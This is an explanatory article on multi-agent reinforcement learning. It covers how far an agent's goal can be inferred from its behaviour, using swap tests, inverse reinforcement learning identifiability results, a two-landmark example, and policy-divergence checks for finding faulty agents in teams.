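The following readings assume that researchers have run enough episodes to separate real differences in reward from noise.

| Pattern of results | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| AB beats AA and BB, and a copy of A retrained beside A recovers the lost reward only by taking over B's job | Complementary roles |
| AB beats AA and BB, but the retrained copy recovers the lost reward while still doing A's job | Unfamiliar partners or a private convention |
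| AA does at least as well as AB, BB does badly, and A alone earns about as much as AB | B is an idler |
| AB beats AA, but removing B costs nothing | B helps only by not doing what A does, as a waiting harvester might |
| AB earns about the sum of what A and B earn alone | Separate work with little coordination |
| AA and BB both beat AB | Failed coordination |
| AB, AA and BB earn the same, and the agents do different work in each episode | Division by position, with no need for different policies |
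| AB, AA and BB earn the same, and the agents do the same work | Harmless habits |
| The difference disappears when both agents have the same information and abilities | Different information or abilities |

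## Does a different policy mean a different goal?

A swap test can show which job an agent does for its team, but not which reward it learned the job from. Suppose an agent covers landmark A in every episode while its partner covers landmark B. Training may have used a team reward, which pays 1 when the two agents between them cover both landmarks. Or it may have used a private reward, which pays 1 when this particular agent is at A. The agent would receive:

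| | Partner at B | Partner at A |
|---|---|---|
| **Team reward, agent at A** | 1 | 0 |
| **Team reward, agent at B** | 0 | 1 |
| **Private reward, agent at A** | 1 | 1 |
| **Private reward, agent at B** | 0 | 0 |

As long as the partner is at B, both rewards are 1 for going to A and 0 for going to B. They differ only when the partner is at A, which never happens, so we couldn't tell which reward produced the behaviour however many episodes of this pair we watched.

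### Moving the partner

The next step is to put the partner at A and see what the agent does. A flexible team player goes to B, because the team now needs an agent there. An agent that pursues a private reward for being at A stays at A. So if the agent goes to B, we can rule out that private reward, at least if the agent is good at earning its reward.

If the agent stays at A, we can't rule out either reward. An agent with a private goal would stay, but so would a rigid specialist that had learned to go to A wherever its partner is. The agent may have become such a specialist because it rarely met a partner at A once its partner had settled on B, so training had little effect on what it would do in that situation. The third agent that Matiisen and colleagues trained on cooperative navigation was probably a rigid specialist.

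Even an agent that goes to B may not have been trained on the team reward. A private reward for standing at whichever landmark the partner has left free would equal the team reward in all four cases. We could try to separate the two by placing the partner in a corner, where the team reward is 0 whatever the agent does and the private reward is 1 at either landmark. But an agent trained on the team reward would probably still go to a landmark, as it did in training.

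Better tests won't remove the problem entirely. Two training runs with different rewards can produce policies that match for every possible observation. These policies will give the same results in every behavioural test, and we can't tell from the policy alone which reward produced it.

### What can be inferred from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would make an agent's observed behaviour optimal or nearly optimal. This reward is rarely unique, even for a single agent. For example, a reward of 0 for everything makes any behaviour optimal. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), several rewards typically remain consistent with the data even with unlimited data.

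Teams add another source of ambiguity, because an agent's best action depends on what the others do. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) show in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one Nash equilibrium can fit many reward structures. They explain that if the second player always takes action *b*, the first player's behaviour constrains its rewards only for situations in which the second player takes *b*. The same explanation applies to the landmark example.

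The 2024 version of their paper illustrates this with two hunters, who each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. In one version of the game, they earn 3 each if both hunt the stag, 1 each if both hunt hares, and 0 if they choose differently. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium, and so is hunting hares together. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that an observer who only ever sees them hunt the stag together can't rule out a different game. In that game, they earn 2 each for hunting the stag together, a lone hare hunter earns 2 while the other hunter gets −1, and both lose 10 if both hunt hares. Hunting the stag together is still an equilibrium, but so is hunting different animals, and hunting hares together no longer is.

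### A precise result

Researchers can say exactly how much one partner's behaviour reveals if they make some strong assumptions. Suppose two agents each choose one action, without seeing the other's choice. The observer knows the partner's policy, and the agent responds to that policy by choosing each action with a probability proportional to

e^(β × the action's average reward over the partner's choices),

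where β is a known number that measures how consistently the agent prefers better actions. With unlimited observations, the observer can then recover the average reward of each action, up to a constant added to all of them. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, use this result as their starting point. Freihaut and Ramponi reach a similar conclusion for games with many steps: without further assumptions about the reward, only this kind of average is identifiable.

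To apply the result to the landmarks, let *x* be how much more the agent earns at A than at B when its partner is at B, and let *y* be the same difference when its partner is at A. The team reward has *x* = 1 and *y* = −1, and the private reward has *x* = 1 and *y* = 1. If the partner goes to B with probability *q*, the agent's choices satisfy

log[P(A)/P(B)] = β[*qx* + (1 − *q*)*y*].

When β = 2 and the partner always goes to B, the agent goes to A 88% of the time under either reward. If the partner picks a landmark by tossing a coin, the agent goes to A half the time under the team reward but still 88% of the time under the private reward.

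The coin-tossing partner separates these two candidates, but it doesn't identify the reward, because one equation can't determine two unknowns. An agent that goes to each landmark half the time could do better by avoiding its partner (*x* = 1, *y* = −1) or by joining it (*x* = −1, *y* = 1).

This ambiguity can make it harder to choose a good policy. Bergerault and colleagues consider a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it in the way described above. The leader has to infer the follower's reward, which is assumed to be a weighted sum of known features, and then choose its own best policy. They prove that in some games, if the leader sees the follower respond to only one fixed leader policy, no method can guarantee with probability above one half that the leader's final choice will be within a certain fixed margin of the best one. This holds however many observations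 the leader collects.

Varying the leader's policy can help show which reward the other agent responds to. In the landmark example, observing the agent with the first partner gives *x* = 1. If the agent responds to the team reward, observing it with the coin-tosser then gives *y* = −1. Bergerault and colleagues developed an algorithm that chooses the leader policies from which it expects to learn most. The leader's loss from misjudging the reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K observations, so four times as many observations halve it. In a simulated game between rangers and poachers, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every method they compared it with. Their results cover games with a single move. An open problem they name is extending the work to games that unfold over time, which would include physical deception.

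All this assumes that the agent responds well to each new partner, which a rigid specialist does not do. Suppose training on the team reward has produced an agent that goes to A 88% of the time whatever its partner does. The first partner gives *x* = 1, as before. The coin-tosser now gives 0.5 + 0.5*y* = 1, so *y* = 1. The calculation wrongly returns the private reward with no sign of the error, and more data would only make that answer more precise.

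### Assumptions that decide the answer

Freihaut and Ramponi also prove that linearly separable rewards are identifiable up to additive constants. A reward is linearly separable if it is the sum of one part that depends on the agent's own action and another that depends on its partner's.

The private reward for being at A is separable, but the team reward for covering both landmarks is not. With a separable reward, moving the partner adds the same amount to both of the agent's options, so *x* must equal *y*. An observer who assumed separability and watched the original pair would find *x* = 1, conclude that *y* = 1, and report a private goal. The observer would do this whichever reward the agents were trained on, because assuming separability rules out the team reward.

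Researchers face a similar difficulty when they try to measure how much an agent cares about its team. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes combining an agent's own reward with those of its teammates, and notes that there is still limited theory about which rewards can be identified in such settings. Suppose an agent gives weight *w* to the team reward and 1 − *w* to the private one. Then *x* = 1 for every *w*, so the original pair gives no evidence about altruism. With the partner at A, *y* = 1 − 2*w*. An agent that always takes its better option will stay at A for any *w* below one half, so an agent that gives the team 40% of the weight will look just as selfish as one that gives it none.

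Records from training can help identify an agent's reward when the finished policy does not. *DIML* (2026) calls inferring individual agents' rewards ill-posed without additional structure. It instead uses the behaviour of agents that are still learning to try to infer the shared rule that turns everyone's actions into payoffs. Early in training, both agents in the landmark example would sometimes go to A. The team reward for this is 0, so training would make them less likely to do it again. The private reward is 1, so training would make our agent more likely to return to A. This difference can no longer be observed once the partner has settled on B.

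### The training objective and the agent's goal

So far, "goal" has meant two things that can differ. The training objective is the quantity that training adjusted the network to increase. Attributing a goal to the trained agent means claiming that it will tend to bring about a certain result in a range of situations, including ones it has not met before.

The rigid specialist was trained on the team reward, but the goal "be at A" predicts its behaviour better. Both descriptions fit while the partner is at B. When the partner moves to A, an agent pursuing the team reward would go to B, but the specialist stays at A. Someone who knew only the training objective would therefore be wrong about what the specialist does with a new partner that goes to A.

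"Be at A" may also credit the agent with a goal it doesn't have. The agent might stay at A only because its network handles an unfamiliar observation badly. Or its policy might depend on the order of its inputs, as the policy of Matiisen and colleagues' third agent did, so that listing the landmarks in a different order would send it somewhere else. If an agent still reaches the same landmark from many starting points, with its inputs reordered and with its usual route blocked, then "be at A" is a useful summary of its policy. If it fails most of these tests, its behavior is better described as a habit.

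People who inspect their own agents can read the reward in the training code, so they seldom need inverse reinforcement learning to find the training objective. They need to predict what the agents will do next. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that identifying a unique reward is often unnecessary, because all the plausible rewards may lead to the same outcome in a given application. If the two agents will work only with each other, it makes no practical difference whether the first has a team goal or a private one, but it does matter once somebody replaces the second agent.

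### Consequences for inspecting teams

We can't conclude that two agents' aims conflict just because their policies differ. Even if we take the distances that Veronese and colleagues measured at face value, they were nearly as large between partners as between opponents.

Unequal results can mislead an inspector in the same way. Grupen found that pursuers needed a mutual reward to learn sophisticated coordination, but that this reward alone did not make their behaviour fair. Without an added constraint, the pursuers learned strategies that steered captures towards one member of the team. An inspector who counted captures might conclude that this pursuer is selfish, when it could be finishing the team's manoeuvre.

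Similar policies don't show that agents share a goal either. At equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time. Their policies are identical, so any measure of policy distance gives 0, yet every win for one player is a loss for the other. Two agents that each earn a private reward for being alone at landmark A could also learn the same policy, and they would get in each other's way.

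An explanation of one agent does not carry over to its teammates either. A rule such as "move left if the goal is to the west" may describe a defender that guards the goal but not one that guards the decoy. In the Cleanup team that Mao and Perrault trained, someone who examined only one of the apple eaters would have learned nothing about the three agents that cleaned the river. Grouping similar agents, as Poupart and colleagues suggest, would reduce the number to examine, but two agents should not be grouped just because they share a reward.

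Some behaviour can be explained only by considering both agents together. The first agent goes to A because its partner covers B, and the partner goes to B because the first agent covers A. They split up because the team gets more reward that way, and training happened to settle on this way of splitting.

In larger teams, inspecting only the agents involved in an incident may miss another relevant agent. Grupen changed agents' estimates of their surroundings in a game about cleaning up pollution. Simple statistics on the effects revealed a collision between agents 1 and 2, but not the full chain of dependencies behind it. A graph of related estimates, built from the same interventions, showed a strong link between agent 1's estimate of the nearest pollution and its estimate of which way agent 4 was facing.

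Approving agents one at a time also gives little evidence of how well they will work as a team. Suppose three agents come from separate training runs, and each has learned to go to one of three landmarks, chosen at random. Each may have done its job perfectly in its original team, but together they will cover all three landmarks in only 6 of the 27 possible combinations, or 22%. An inspection report should therefore record which partners an agent was tested with, and the team should be tested again if one of them is replaced.

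### When divergence is a reason to look closer

Divergence can still help an inspector find faulty agents. An agent with a faulty reward, a broken sensor or a habit of idling may well behave differently from its teammates, and measuring policy distance is an easy way to find it among hundreds of others. The measure is less informative if agents without these problems often diverge too.

An invented example shows why unexpected divergence deserves more attention than divergence in general. Of 1,000 agents, 50 have a fault, and 90% of the faulty ones diverge from their teammates. If the task favours specialists and half the healthy agents diverge too, an inspector who flags every diverging agent will flag 45 faulty agents and 475 healthy ones, so only about 9% of the flagged agents have a fault. If the agents all do the same work and only 5% of the healthy ones diverge, almost half of the flagged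 agents have a fault. Warehouse robots that suddenly diverge after growing more alike would therefore be worth investigating, while two defenders that differ from the start of a task with two landmarks would be less surprising.

Poupart and colleagues see interpretability as a way to automate oversight of multi-agent systems, whose behaviour is harder to follow because the agents interact. They also warn that methods for explaining trained networks often produce "metrics with limited predictive power", and they call for better ways to evaluate these methods. One way to evaluate policy distance would be to plant known faults in some teams, such as a private reward for one member, and count how many faults the measure detects and how many ordinary specialists it flags.

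Once an inspector has flagged a pair, the quickest check is usually to read the reward code. Records of what each agent did, tests with other partners and Grupen's interventions can then help distinguish a lazy agent from a specialist. If the agent doesn't adapt to a new partner, the inspector has found a limitation of the team, whether or not it counts as a conflict of goals.
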